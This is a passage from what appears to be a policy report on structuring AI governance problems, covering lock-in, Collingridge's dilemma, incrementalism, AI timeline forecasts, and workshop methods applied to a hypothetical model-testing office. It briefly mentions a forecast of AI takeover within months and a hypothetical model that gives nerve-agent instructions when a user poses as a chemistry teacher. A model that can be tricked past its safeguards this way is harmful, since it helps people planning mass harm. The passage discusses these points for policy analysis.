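The records are better evidence for the sequence of events than for a link between lock-in and cost. The researchers looked for signs of lock-in in two projects and had no similar projects without it for comparison. Overruns are common in large transport projects; earlier work by Flyvbjerg and others found them in 86% of such projects, with an average of 28%. Early estimates also tend to be low for ordinary reasons, such as features that designers have yet to add. Some plans also changed, as when Dutch ministers replaced their first transport plan after a poor reception and the planners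 of the high-speed line added a stop at Antwerp under public pressure. Cantarelli and colleagues accept that early commitment can help a project by preventing delay. They use "lock-in" only for over-commitment to an inefficient course, which makes it bad by definition, while other writers use it for any choice that is hard to undo.

If ministers have already signed an international agreement and promised a particular law, they have made the real decision before the formal one, and a public consultation on what the law is for probably comes too late for people who want to question the problem definition.

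### Collingridge's dilemma of control

A government that avoids committing early may face a different problem, which Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, governments can still change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to know what to change. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects become evident only after people have built the technology into products, used it on a large scale and arranged other things around it, and by then it is hard to control.

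Imagine a country whose schools begin to use AI tutors. In the first year, the education ministry could ban the tutors with a letter, but it has no evidence that they do harm. Ten years later, it has good evidence that pupils who learned with them give up quickly on hard problems. But by then the schools have cut a third of their teaching posts, and new teachers have never planned a lesson without the software.

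Collingridge advised people to accept that they are deciding in ignorance and to prefer decisions they can reverse or correct later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He also found that entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale make mature technologies inflexible. Competition could make it hard for a single school to give up AI tutors, for example, because parents might move their children to a school that kept the tutors.

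The dilemma limits what problem structuring can achieve. A workshop can bring out what its members know and where they disagree, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has yet. If the education ministry postponed every decision until it fully understood the problem, the schools would end up deciding for it. Collingridge's advice to keep options open is more useful here, and operations researchers have developed methods for doing so. The advice does not help with irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

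### Lindblom and the case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that policymakers could manage well without fully defining the problem. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagines an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the administrator would rank all the relevant values, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it served them. Lindblom called this the "root" method because it starts from fundamentals each time. He thought that nobody could carry it out for a complex problem, and that administrators actually use a "branch" method, in which they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and adjust it when they see what happens.

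In the branch method, people choose goals and study the means at the same time, rather than settling their values first, according to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*. An administrator may be unable to say how much unemployment a point of inflation is worth, yet clearly prefer one particular budget to another. Lindblom also thought that people could agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. For example, American liberals supported an extension of old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives supported it to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. A workshop that made both groups spell out their objectives might have destroyed the agreement. According to the University of Texas' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom defended small steps as efficient, because officials can analyse a few practical options quickly, and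 as ultimately responsive to the goals of a broad enough range of people.

Acting can also reveal what discussion cannot. A regulator unsure which harms of AI matter most could require the five largest developers to report serious incidents, read the first hundred reports, and then decide what to ask for next. Rittel and Webber's point that the solution people have in mind shapes what they need to know supports Lindblom. Legislators also amend AI laws after adopting them, so the first version of a law need not be final.

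Lindblom's method depends on the effects of each step appearing soon enough for someone to correct it, and on the step being reversible. AI policy does not always meet these conditions. Small steps can also add up to a commitment that nobody intended, as happened with the American tax exemption for hospital plans. Between 1937 and 1945, the next million Blue Cross members never looked like a decision about the whole health system. Critics of the textbook method therefore have reason to examine where a series of small steps is leading, which requires some of the analysis Lindblom hoped to avoid.

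*Incrementalism*, a review written more than half a century after his paper, concludes that his complete strategy has almost disappeared, but that its main rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields. People often combine these rules with optimisation, which is part of the approach he opposed. His ideas also have much in common with Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat incrementalism as a central theme of Collingridge's work.

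### The objection that there is no time

A more urgent objection comes from people who expect AI to transform the world very soon. The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

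The forecasters' main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters calculated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a figure below 4%.

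If they are right, a government that spends six months working out what the problem is might use up half the time it has left. Even so, their forecast does not support adopting whichever law is ready first. They want developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similar plea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In both proposals, the time available is something people can change. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says explicitly that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time.

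But a pause is also an intervention, and a government can commit to it too early. Whether a pause is reversible depends on what rivals do during it. Its supporters might argue that it is a good choice when little is known because developers can lift it whenever they like, but lifting it would not restore the lead of the countries that had paused if a rival had overtaken them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Lifland was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

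The forecasts have changed a good deal within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, but a ministry that had planned its work around the February figure would have had to revise its plans before the end of the year.

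Some critics also question the last step of the argument. Tadepalli, who had earlier endorsed METR's findings, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the findings concern the automation of AI research. They leave open whether automated research would quickly produce systems that surpass experts in everything else. Such systems may need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. If he is right, there may be years to define some problems, such as job losses across the economy. But there would still be very little time to define the problem of overseeing AI systems that do AI research, because Anthropic and its competitors already use such systems.

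### Locking in a policy on purpose

Lock-in can also protect a good policy from people who later want to abandon it. Levin and colleagues recommend creating it deliberately for climate change, where governments keep promising to act and then delay when they have to bear the costs. They compare deliberate lock-in to a smoker who knows on Monday that she will crave a cigarette on Thursday, and pays someone to hide the packet. They argue that societies should likewise "constrain our future selves".

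Levin and colleagues propose that policymakers ask what would make a measure immediately hard to reverse, what would entrench support for it over time, and what would bring more people under it. Policymakers would then deliberately use the same processes that entrenched private health insurance. A policy can become harder to reverse as people invest in it, its benefits can grow, and newcomers can reinforce the support of those already covered. Levin and colleagues consider immediate stickiness useful but not essential, because it only gives support time to grow.

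British Columbia's carbon tax is one of their examples. The province introduced it in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne, rising by 5 dollars a year. It used the revenue to cut other taxes, which pleased businesses, and shared some of it with municipalities and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral. These bodies would lose money if a later government repealed the tax. The consumer tax lasted until April 2025, when the province abolished it.

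The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) gives another example in an article on the work of Benjamin Cashore, one of Levin's co-authors. Moose reduce the amount of carbon that northern forests store, so a government could issue more hunting licences. Businesses would grow up around the hunting, and closing them down would be politically difficult.

Levin and colleagues warn that a coalition built around a weak standard may entrench it, and that governments may back the wrong technology. California's early subsidies for wind power produced cheap turbines that worked badly, and helped spread the belief that alternative energy was unreliable. Germany did better by supporting research on a variety of turbine designs. They also oppose "big bang" policies that demand immediate change from everyone, because these either fail to win support or cause a shock that makes people resist them.

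Levin and colleagues assume that people already know what the problem is. They use scientists' definition of climate change throughout, and they want deliberations to draw on it and rely less on consensus among interested parties. Greenhouse gas emissions give them a quantity to reduce. AI governance has no equivalent, and the same techniques would entrench a mistaken definition as firmly as a sound one. The case for deliberate lock-in is therefore stronger for measures that would be useful under several definitions. An independent inspectorate with a legal right to examine models would help the security adviser, the computer scientist and the civil-rights lawyer, whereas a law that fixed one biological test and one pass mark would help only the security adviser, and perhaps only for a short time.

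### When structuring is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement between hurrying and waiting depends on. Let *p₀* be the chance that a regulator addresses the right problem if it acts at once, and *p₁* the chance if it structures the problem first. Let *L* be the loss from addressing the wrong problem instead of the right one, and *C* the cost of the delay, including the workshops. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p₀*) × *L*. Structuring first has an expected loss of (1 − *p₁*) × *L* + *C*. Structuring is therefore worthwhile if

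(*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L* > *C*.

Imagine a regulator about to issue a rule on biological tests for frontier models. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this addresses the right problem, and that three months of structuring would raise the chance to 75%. Addressing the wrong problem would cost society €200 million in wasted effort and harm that a better rule would have prevented. Each month without a rule costs €6 million, and the workshops cost €1 million. Structuring brings an expected gain of 0.15 × €200 million, or €30 million, for a cost of €19 million, so the regulator should wait. The answer changes with the circumstances:

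| Situation | Rise in chance | Loss if wrong | Expected gain | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 points | €200m | €30m | €19m | Structure first |
| The rule is easy to revise | 15 points | €80m | €12m | €19m | Act now |
| Each month of delay costs €15m | 15 points | €200m | €30m | €46m | Act now |
| The same, with no chance to correct a mistake | 15 points | €400m | €60m | €46m | Structure first |
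| Each month costs €15m, but structuring takes two weeks and costs €0.5m | 5 points | €200m | €10m | €8m | Structure first |

In Lindblom's case, shown in the second row, the regulator can correct a mistake quickly, so the mistake does less harm and the regulator may as well act and learn. Lock-in has the opposite effect because the mistake lasts longer. Short AI timelines can strengthen the case both for acting quickly and for structuring the problem first. They make each month of delay more harmful, but they may also leave time for only one attempt, which makes choosing the wrong problem more harmful too. People who expect powerful AI in 2027 therefore have a good reason to prefer two weeks of structuring to three months, and a weaker reason to do none.

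The least certain number is the rise in the chance of addressing the right problem. The 16-point gap in Nutt's study between stated objectives and ready-made ideas cannot be used for it, because that gap measures whether organisations kept using a decision. The formula also works only if there is one right problem and everyone agrees how bad it would be to miss it. The security adviser and the civil-rights lawyer would enter different losses and might reach opposite conclusions.

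The regulator can also reduce the harm from delay by issuing a temporary rule with an expiry date while the workshops go on. This works only if the rule expires, which is less likely once the minister has told voters that the rule made AI safe.

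## Methods for comparing different views of a problem

If a regulator holds a workshop for rival parties without structuring the discussion, they will probably repeat the positions they arrived with. Several problem structuring methods make the workshop more useful by having the parties compare specific parts of their views. They compare purposes in soft systems methodology, beliefs about causes in strategic options development and analysis, and the assumptions behind their plans in strategic assumption surfacing and testing.

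To see how each method works, suppose a government has promised to set up an office that will test frontier models before release. It has money for twenty examiners but no agreement on what they should look for. A security agency wants them to find models that could help terrorists, while a consumer regulator wants them to find models that give customers bad advice about medicines and loans. The cabinet asks an official to run workshops with both.

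### Soft systems methodology

In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland (2000) recalls that early in his work on the method, a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked him how to improve the Concorde project. Checkland and a colleague assumed it was an engineering project. He later thought that a political definition might have been at least as useful, because Britain wanted to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle treated the aircraft as a test of Britain's sincerity. A team using the political definition might worry more about keeping the British and French governments committed than about finding cheaper ways to build the aircraft.

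Checkland and John Poulter explain the method in a chapter of *Systems Approaches to Making Change*, edited by Reynolds and Holwell (2020). People find out about a situation, model some purposes, compare the models with reality and decide what to change, going back to earlier steps as they learn.

Finding out about a problem begins with a rich picture, a hand-drawn sketch of the people involved, what they do, what they want and where they clash. Checkland and Poulter prefer a drawing because it lets people take in many relationships at once. In their example, a headteacher must choose who will provide school meals. The others involved are a caterer who wants the contract, parents who want healthier food at the same price, pupils who like burgers, and a chairman of governors who runs a catering company and urges her to be entrepreneurial. The facilitator shows the sketch to the people in it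 and asks what is missing or wrong.

A picture of the testing office might show the security agency behind a locked door, the consumer regulator beside a heap of complaints, and the developers in the middle, holding the models. The developers currently lend each model to a small team at the science ministry for five days, as a favour.

The next step is to write root definitions. A root definition describes an imagined system for achieving one purpose, as someone with one particular worldview would see it. Checkland and Poulter suggest the form "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". The security agency might write:

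> A system owned by the cabinet's security committee, in which vetted examiners test each model in secret to stop the release of any that would help someone carry out a mass killing, in order to protect the country from terrorists and hostile states, within secrecy laws and the access that developers allow.

The consumer regulator might write:

> A system owned by parliament in which product inspectors inform customers about each model's faults by testing the model on everyday tasks before release and publishing the results, in order to help customers avoid harmful products, within trade secrets law and a fixed budget.

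The authors then check that each definition covers six elements, whose initials spell CATWOE:

| Element | Security agency | Consumer regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers**: who benefits or suffers | Possible victims of an attack; developers whose models it blocks | People who buy and use models; developers who lose sales |
| **Actors**: who does the work | Vetted examiners | Product inspectors |
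| **Transformation**: what changes into what | Untested models into cleared or blocked ones | Uninformed customers into informed ones |
| **Worldview**: what makes this worth doing | A few capabilities could kill thousands, and publicity helps attackers | Common faults hurt many people, and publicity makes companies fix them |
| **Owner**: who could stop it | The cabinet's security committee | Parliament |
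| **Environment**: what it has to accept | Secrecy laws; limited access | Trade-secrets law; a fixed budget |

An activity model lists what people would have to do to carry out a root definition, and arrows show which activities depend on others. Checkland and Poulter recommend five to nine activities, because people can think about that many at once. Each phrase of the definition should lead to something in the model, and each activity should trace back to the definition.

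| | Security agency | Consumer regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what attacks hostile groups are planning | Find out what customers use models for |
| 2 | Vet examiners | Train inspectors |
| 3 | Design secret tests (needs 1) | Design everyday tests (needs 1) |
| 4 | Obtain the model before release | Obtain the version that customers will get |
| 5 | Test for dangerous capabilities (needs 2, 3 and 4) | Test for common faults (needs 2, 3 and 4) |
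| 6 | Clear or block the release (needs 5) | Publish the results (needs 5) |

Each model also needs measures of success. Efficacy means the activities produce the intended result, efficiency means they do so without wasting resources, and effectiveness means the result serves the longer-term aim. In Checkland and Poulter's example, a drug that cures a headache is efficacious, but it may be ineffective if the headache was a symptom of something more serious.

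| Measure | Security agency | Consumer regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy** | Share of dangerous models that the office blocks | Share of customers who know a model's main faults |
| **Efficiency** | Examiner-days per model | Cost per published report |
| **Effectiveness** | Attackers get less help from AI | Fewer customers come to harm |

With these measures, the two agencies could judge the same work in opposite ways. Suppose an examiner discovers that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user claims to be a chemistry teacher. The security agency would consider the work a success if the office blocked the model and kept the trick quiet. The regulator would want customers to know that the model's safeguards were weak. Another model might regularly recommend the wrong dose of a heart medicine and still pass every test the security agency designed.

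The participants then compare the models with reality. For each activity in a model, they ask whether it happens now, who does it, how, and how anyone judges the result. People easily forget that the models are only a source of questions. Checkland and Poulter describe a distribution manager who kept modelling what his department already did, which would have left him comparing current practice with itself.

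Both agencies' models require the office to obtain the version of the AI model that the developer will release. The comparison shows that it does not, because developers lend the science ministry an early version and keep changing it afterwards. Neither agency's model includes anyone who decides how to divide five days between two sets of tests. Checkland and Poulter advise adding models that cut across existing departments, and suggest that a model of resource allocation is nearly always worth considering. The workshop might therefore write a third root definition, for a system that allocates testing time.

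The last step is to look for changes that are both "arguably desirable", given the models, and "culturally feasible" for these particular people. Checkland and Poulter look for an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can live with. They consider consensus rare except on trivial matters. For example, during Britain's coal strikes of the 1970s, striking miners still went down every pit each day to keep the pumps running. They and the Coal Board disagreed about pay, but neither was willing to let the mines flood.

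The two agencies might agree on a law giving the office four weeks with the final version of each model. The office would run both sets of tests and publish the results, but a joint panel could delay the release of any instructions for misuse by up to a year. The agency would still think publicity dangerous, and the regulator would still suspect that secrecy protects companies. The plan might also need what Checkland and Poulter call enabling action, such as security vetting for the regulator's panel members.

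Researchers can evaluate such a method by comparing many groups that use it with many that do not. Checkland has argued since 1972 that nobody can prove that such a method works, because if a user reports success, an improvised approach might have done better, and if a user reports failure, the user may have been incompetent. His objection is fair for a single project, which nobody can run twice.

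### Strategic options development and analysis

The dispute over the testing office is partly about causes. The regulator believes publicity makes developers fix their faults, while the agency believes it teaches attackers what to try. Strategic options development and analysis (SODA) brings out beliefs like these, mainly through a causal map, a diagram of statements joined by arrows that show what people think leads to what. Ackermann and Eden, in *Strategic options development and analysis*, describe SODA's aim as a negotiated agreement about how to act.

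In the original version, the facilitator interviews each participant alone and maps what that person thinks, with arrows running from means to ends. The facilitator asks why something matters, which leads up towards goals, and what would bring it about, which leads down towards options.

Each statement should include a contrast. This idea comes from the psychologist George Kelly, who thought people make sense of the world through pairs of opposites. Georgiou (2012), in *Messing about in transformations*, points out that calling someone pleasant rather than rude means something different from calling them pleasant rather than alluring. Similarly, both agencies might ask for "independent" examiners, but the security agency could mean independent rather than paid by developers, while the regulator could mean independent rather than controlled by spies.

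A map can help even one person. In their chapter in Reynolds and Holwell, Ackermann and Eden describe how one of them spent an evening mapping the worries of a lecturer who was finishing a doctorate and bringing up a small son while her husband worked abroad. None of the statements on the map was new to her, but she could now see how her worries affected one another. After another evening's work on the map, she decided to resign and used it to explain her decision to the head of department.

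The facilitator then merges the individual maps, combining statements that mean the same thing. Ackermann and Eden note that two people may use the same phrase for different ideas, or argue fiercely until they discover they are making the same point in different words. To tell whether two statements match, the facilitator therefore has to check what each one leads to and what leads to it.

Merging the two agencies' maps might produce the nine statements below. The dots stand for "rather than". A minus sign means that the first half of one statement leads to the second half of the other. In this map, that means embarrassed developers hold back.

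| | Statement | Leads to | Links in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examiners get the final model … an early version | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests find serious faults … miss them | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 3 | Reports embarrass developers … reassure them | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | Developers cooperate … hold back | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | The public trusts the office … suspects it | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | Parliament strengthens the office's powers … lets them lapse | 1 | 2 |
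| 7 | Attackers get less help from models … more | – | 2 |
| 8 | Customers suffer less harm … more | – | 2 |
| 9 | The office publishes its results … keeps them secret | 3, 5, −7, 8 | 4 |

Statements 7 and 8 have arrows coming in but none going out, which usually marks them as goals. Statement 9 has arrows going out but none coming in, so it is an option the office could choose. Statement 2 has the most links, although the agencies arrived ready to argue about publication. Both goals depend on finding serious faults, which in turn depends on getting the final model.

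The map also contains two loops. In the first, better access helps examiners find serious faults, the reports embarrass developers, and the developers hold back, which makes access worse again (1–2–3–4–1). This loop limits itself because it has an odd number of minus signs, in this case one. The second loop has no minus signs, so it reinforces itself. Better access leads to more discoveries, public trust, stronger legal powers and still better access (1–2–5–6–1). The same loop can also reinforce poor access, which leads to missed faults, suspicion and weaker powers. The two agencies might therefore ask parliament for a legal right of access at the start, before the first embarrassing report.

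Counting links is only a rough guide to how central an idea is. A facilitator who split statement 3 into four smaller ones would make embarrassment look more central, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. The arrows also record only what people believe, so if the regulator is wrong about publicity, the merged map will contain the same mistake.

Individual interviews take a lot of time, and Eden and Ackermann's method later shifted towards having a group build one map together. Abuabara and Paucar-Caceres (2021), in *Surveying applications of Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)*, reviewed 200 articles published between 1989 and 2018 and found that people mostly used the method to model a situation and give participants a common understanding of it, and less often to support negotiation. If the two agencies stopped at a common understanding, they would still have no plan for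 the office.

### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing for cases in which the parties already have rival plans that rest on sharply conflicting assumptions. They thought planners often bring such assumptions to a problem without noticing them.

The facilitator first puts people who think alike into the same group, so that the groups differ from each other as much as possible. One group might favour secret tests and the other published ones. Each group lists the people who could affect its plan, or whom the plan would affect, and asks what it has to assume about each of them for the plan to work. It then rates each assumption by how important it is to the plan and how certain the group is that it is true. On a scale of one to ten, the results might be:

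| Plan | Assumption | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Vetted examiners will not leak | 6 | 8 |
| Secret tests | Developers will hand over the final model | 8 | 5 |
| Secret tests | Attackers cannot get the same help from models they can already download | 9 | 3 |
| Published tests | Inspectors will work for public-sector pay | 5 | 7 |
| Published tests | Developers fix faults after bad publicity | 8 | 6 |
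| Published tests | The reports will teach attackers little that they could not already find out | 9 | 3 |

The debate concentrates on assumptions that are important and uncertain. Each group presents its own assumptions while the others ask only clarifying questions. The groups then challenge each other's assumptions, and each may drop or weaken some of its own. Finally, they try to build a combined plan on the assumptions they have kept, and turn the remaining disagreements into research questions.

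In this example, the weakest assumption of each plan depends on how much help attackers can already get elsewhere. If they can get a lot, blocking one more model protects few people, and publishing its weaknesses reveals little. If they can get hardly any, secrecy matters much more. The groups could therefore commission one study to inform both plans. Meanwhile, the office could publish its findings about medicines and loans, which neither group considers useful to attackers.

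The debate is less likely to expose an assumption that both groups share. Both plans treat the people at risk as either victims of an attack or customers. But a welfare office might use a model to assess a woman's claim and wrongly refuse it, and she would be neither. She did not choose or use the model, so a published report would not help her avoid it.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

Her absence is the result of a boundary judgement. Werner Ulrich, who studied with Churchman, devised twelve questions for exposing such judgements. They fall into four groups, which concern who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts, and who is affected but has no part in the planning. People answer each question twice, first for the plan as it is and then for the plan as they think it ought to be. A critic of the testing office might answer one question from each group as follows:

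| Question | As it is | As it ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Ministers, who can say that they acted; customers; possible victims of an attack | Everyone whom a model's faults may harm |
| Who decides? | The cabinet; in practice also developers, who control access | A body that can demand access and answers to parliament |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of developers' engineers and security analysts | Also that of pharmacists, welfare advisers and independent researchers |
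| Who is affected but absent? | Welfare claimants; people in countries that import the models | Someone whom claimants chose to speak for them |

A developer or a security official would fill in the right-hand column differently, and the questions do not determine whose answers are correct. But they make it harder to present a boundary as a technical matter. For example, an official who wants to exclude welfare claimants has to say so and give a reason.

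Sydelko, Midgley and Espinosa (2020), in *A Systemic Intervention Approach to Designing Interagency Responses to Wicked Problems*, recommend examining boundaries before choosing a structuring method, because a misleading first impression of the problem may lead people to choose the wrong method. They followed this order with American agencies trying to understand how international drug organisations recruit from local gangs, using Chicago as their example.

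A group could go on widening its boundaries until it ran out of time. According to Sydelko and colleagues, Ulrich accepted that practical limits always cut the process short. He wanted the people involved to agree that the stopping point was reasonable. If they could not agree, he wanted decision-makers to explain why the discussion had to end.

### Whether workshops favour the powerful

Critics object that structuring workshops favour the facilitator, whoever picks the participants, and people who already have power. For example, the official who answers Ulrich's questions for the testing office may also have sent out the invitations.

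Soft systems methodology favors powerful people because it requires changes to be culturally feasible. In their chapter in Reynolds and Holwell, Checkland and Poulter recall interviewing two managers at a consultancy who began to disagree. One of them said, "you're NKT; I'm KT". Tom was the firm's dead founder, and the initials stood for "never knew Tom" and "knew Tom". Checkland and Poulter concluded that only changes supported by people who had known Tom were likely to be feasible. This was probably realistic, but it also let those people rule out any change that would weaken their position.

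Facilitators have power too. Checkland and Poulter count preparing the minutes of a meeting as a source of power, and a facilitator who words the statements on a causal map has a similar role. Ackermann and Eden advise against starting with a contentious issue if the group is not emotionally ready for it. This is sensible, but a facilitator who depends on the science ministry for future work might keep postponing the issue until the workshop is over.

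The choice of participants can exclude a view of the problem before discussion begins. If the official invites six developers, the security agency and the consumer regulator, none of them has a strong reason to mention welfare claims. The group may then sincerely agree on a problem definition that omits those claims.

These difficulties are worse in AI governance because developers hold most of the technical knowledge. They know how they trained their models, the results of their own tests and what they plan to release next. Checkland and Poulter describe control over information as a common source of power in organisations. Suppose an engineer from a developer tells the workshop that a proposed test would take six months. The other participants may suspect that three weeks would be enough, but none of them has run such a test on a model of that size.

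Developers' information advantage would affect all three methods. When participants compare their activity models with reality, they rely on developers for much of their information. Engineers can add detailed causes and consequences to a causal map, which makes their concerns look central. In a debate about assumptions, they can rate "our tests detect dangerous capabilities" as nearly certain, and only they have the data to dispute it. The workshop may end up defining safety as whatever developers already measure. Excluding developers would not solve this, because the group would lose knowledge it needs and might design tests that nobody could run.

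Defenders of the methods can reply that power affects decisions whether or not anyone holds a workshop. Without one, a minister might discuss the testing office with developers over dinner, and the welfare adviser would not know what they had said. In a workshop, the developers' claims are on the wall for others to challenge. Ackermann and Eden argue that people who see their views go onto a shared map are more likely to find the process fair and to carry out its results. They still expect any meaningful change to create winners and losers.

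The methods also include some safeguards against letting the views of powerful people dominate. Checkland and Poulter object to a RAND Corporation manager's view that analysts should serve a decision-maker with legitimate power. They want the practitioner to list many possible "issue owners", including people who are only affected by the situation, and to build models from their worldviews too. Separate SODA interviews let a junior inspector speak before hearing the agency head's view. Sydelko and colleagues stress the need to stop powerful stakeholders and experts from imposing their own boundaries on others.

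This works well where the problem is status or shyness. It works less well where one side knows things that the others cannot check, because a facilitator cannot draw out what a developer chooses not to mention. A biased workshop may do more harm than a private dinner, since developers can later cite a map that the regulator and the security agency helped draw. The government would have to correct this imbalance outside the workshop, for example by giving inspectors a legal right to examine models and paying independent researchers to advise the other participants.

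The official could also have the regulator, the security agency and the welfare advisers build their map first, with help from independent researchers, and then have the developers propose changes to it. Everyone could then see which statements and links the developers had added or removed, and the others could ask for evidence before accepting each change.

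## Methods for deciding what to settle now and what to leave open

A group that has compared its views of a problem may still disagree when a decision is due, but it may not have to settle everything at once. The strategic choice approach and robustness analysis help a group decide which choices to make now and which to leave for later.

Suppose a government wants a law requiring someone to report AI incidents to a public body, and ministers have promised a bill within three months. The officials drafting it do not know whether the worst incidents will come from a few very capable models or from thousands of ordinary uses in banks and hospitals. Their advisers also disagree about which the law should mainly address.

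### The strategic choice approach

John Friend developed the strategic choice approach with Allen Hickling. Hobbs, in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*, calls its origins empirical rather than theoretical. Friend wanted people to start from the decisions they currently face, find out which uncertainties stand in the way, and commit in stages. In *STRAD 2 for Windows*, a manual for software based on the approach, Friend (2002) contrasts it with methods that gather all the information before producing a comprehensive plan.

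A typical workshop brings 6 to 15 people together for between half a day and two days, with flip charts around the walls. Facilitators have used the approach on major environmental issues, especially in the Netherlands, according to *The strategic choice approach in environmental policy-making*. The work has four modes:

- **Shaping:** What choices does the group face, and which should it concentrate on?
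- **Designing:** What options does it have for each choice, and which options can go together?
- **Comparing:** What would the combinations do, and which does the group prefer?
- **Choosing:** What should it do about its main uncertainties, and what should it commit itself to now?

The group can switch between modes at any time. Friend advises against spending too long in any one mode and suggests looking at the form of the final package early, even if much work remains.

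### Shaping and designing the law

The officials first list everything that concerns them about the law. They then sort the list into decision areas (choices they can make), comparison areas (standards for judging those choices, such as cost) and uncertainty areas (doubts or disagreements that make it hard to choose). A choice that belongs to someone else, such as whether neighbouring countries will share their incident reports, usually counts as an uncertainty.

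If the list of decision areas is long, the group draws lines between the connected ones and picks a few to focus on, because they are important, urgent or closely linked. The officials might put aside the size of the fines and keep these three:

| Decision area | Options |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | **C**: developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold); **K**: developers whose model passes a test for dangerous capabilities; **D**: deployers, such as banks and hospitals that use a model |
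| What triggers a report? | **H**: harm to someone; **P**: the discovery of a dangerous capability; **N**: a near miss |
| Who receives it? | **I**: a national AI institute; **S**: the regulator for the sector, such as medicines or banking |

Taking one option from each area gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible laws. CPI, for instance, would require developers above the compute threshold to tell the institute when they discover a dangerous capability.

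The officials then look for pairs of options that cannot go together, which Friend calls option bars. They bar D with P, because a hospital that rents access to a model cannot test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They also bar P with S, because a banking regulator has nowhere secure to keep a report on such a model. The two bars remove DPI, DPS, CPS and KPS, which leaves 14 laws.

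Georgiou (2019) traces this way of working to Harary and colleagues, who called it the "analysis of interconnected decision areas" in 1965. They asked how many feasible solutions a problem has and which options make up each one, and solved a special case with seven options in three decision areas. The incident law has eight options, so the officials can still list the combinations by hand. For a larger problem, they might use Friend's software, which keeps a running estimate of the number of feasible combinations. It multiplies the total number of combinations by the share that remains open in each pair of decision areas. For the incident law, this gives 18 × 8/9 × 5/6, or about 13.3. The estimate is slightly too low because both bars exclude DPS and the formula only partly accounts for this overlap. The software finds the actual combinations when it draws them as a branching tree.

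An option bar is only the group's judgement. An official who hopes to run the new institute might be quick to say that sector regulators cannot keep secrets. The software therefore lets people mark a bar as doubtful, record the reason for it, and suspend the reason to see what would change. If the government gave the sector regulators secure storage for reports, CPS and KPS would become possible again. DPS would still be impossible because of the other bar, so there would be 16 laws.

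### Comparing the laws that remain

In Friend's method, the group compares two alternatives at a time, so it doesn't need a single score for each law. For each comparison area, it judges whether one alternative's advantage over the other is negligible, marginal, significant, considerable or extreme, and marks how unsure it is. The officials might decide that KPI has a considerable advantage over KHI in early warning, because developers would report a danger before it hurt anyone. KHI might have an advantage in cost that could be anything from negligible to significant. The group discards an alternative only if it sees little risk of regretting that choice.

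After several such comparisons, the officials reject eight of the 14 laws:

- The institute will be too small to handle reports from thousands of deployers (DHI and DNI).
- Sector regulators lack the experts to interpret reports from developers (CHS, CNS, KHS and KNS).
- Near misses from every bank and hospital would overwhelm the sector regulators (DNS).
- A compute threshold misses dangerous small models, and a harm trigger gives no early warning. The officials could accept either weakness alone but not both together (CHI).

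The table shows what they think of all 18 combinations.

| | H to I | H to S | P to I | P to S | N to I | N to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | Rejected | Rejected | Acceptable | Barred | Acceptable | Rejected |
| **K** | Acceptable | Rejected | Acceptable | Barred | Acceptable | Rejected |
| **D** | Rejected | Acceptable | Barred | Barred | Rejected | Rejected |

### Three kinds of uncertainty

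The officials now have six acceptable laws and cannot agree which is best. Friend noticed that people in this situation tend to argue for different remedies. Some want more research, some want clearer guidance on policy, and some want to bring in related decisions that other people are making. He took this to mean that they were facing different kinds of uncertainty:

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Suitable response |
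|---|---|---|
| About the surroundings | Does the capability test pick out the models that are really dangerous? | Technical: a trial, a survey or a forecast |
| About values | Should a company have to report a mistake that hurt nobody? | Political: ask ministers or the people they represent |
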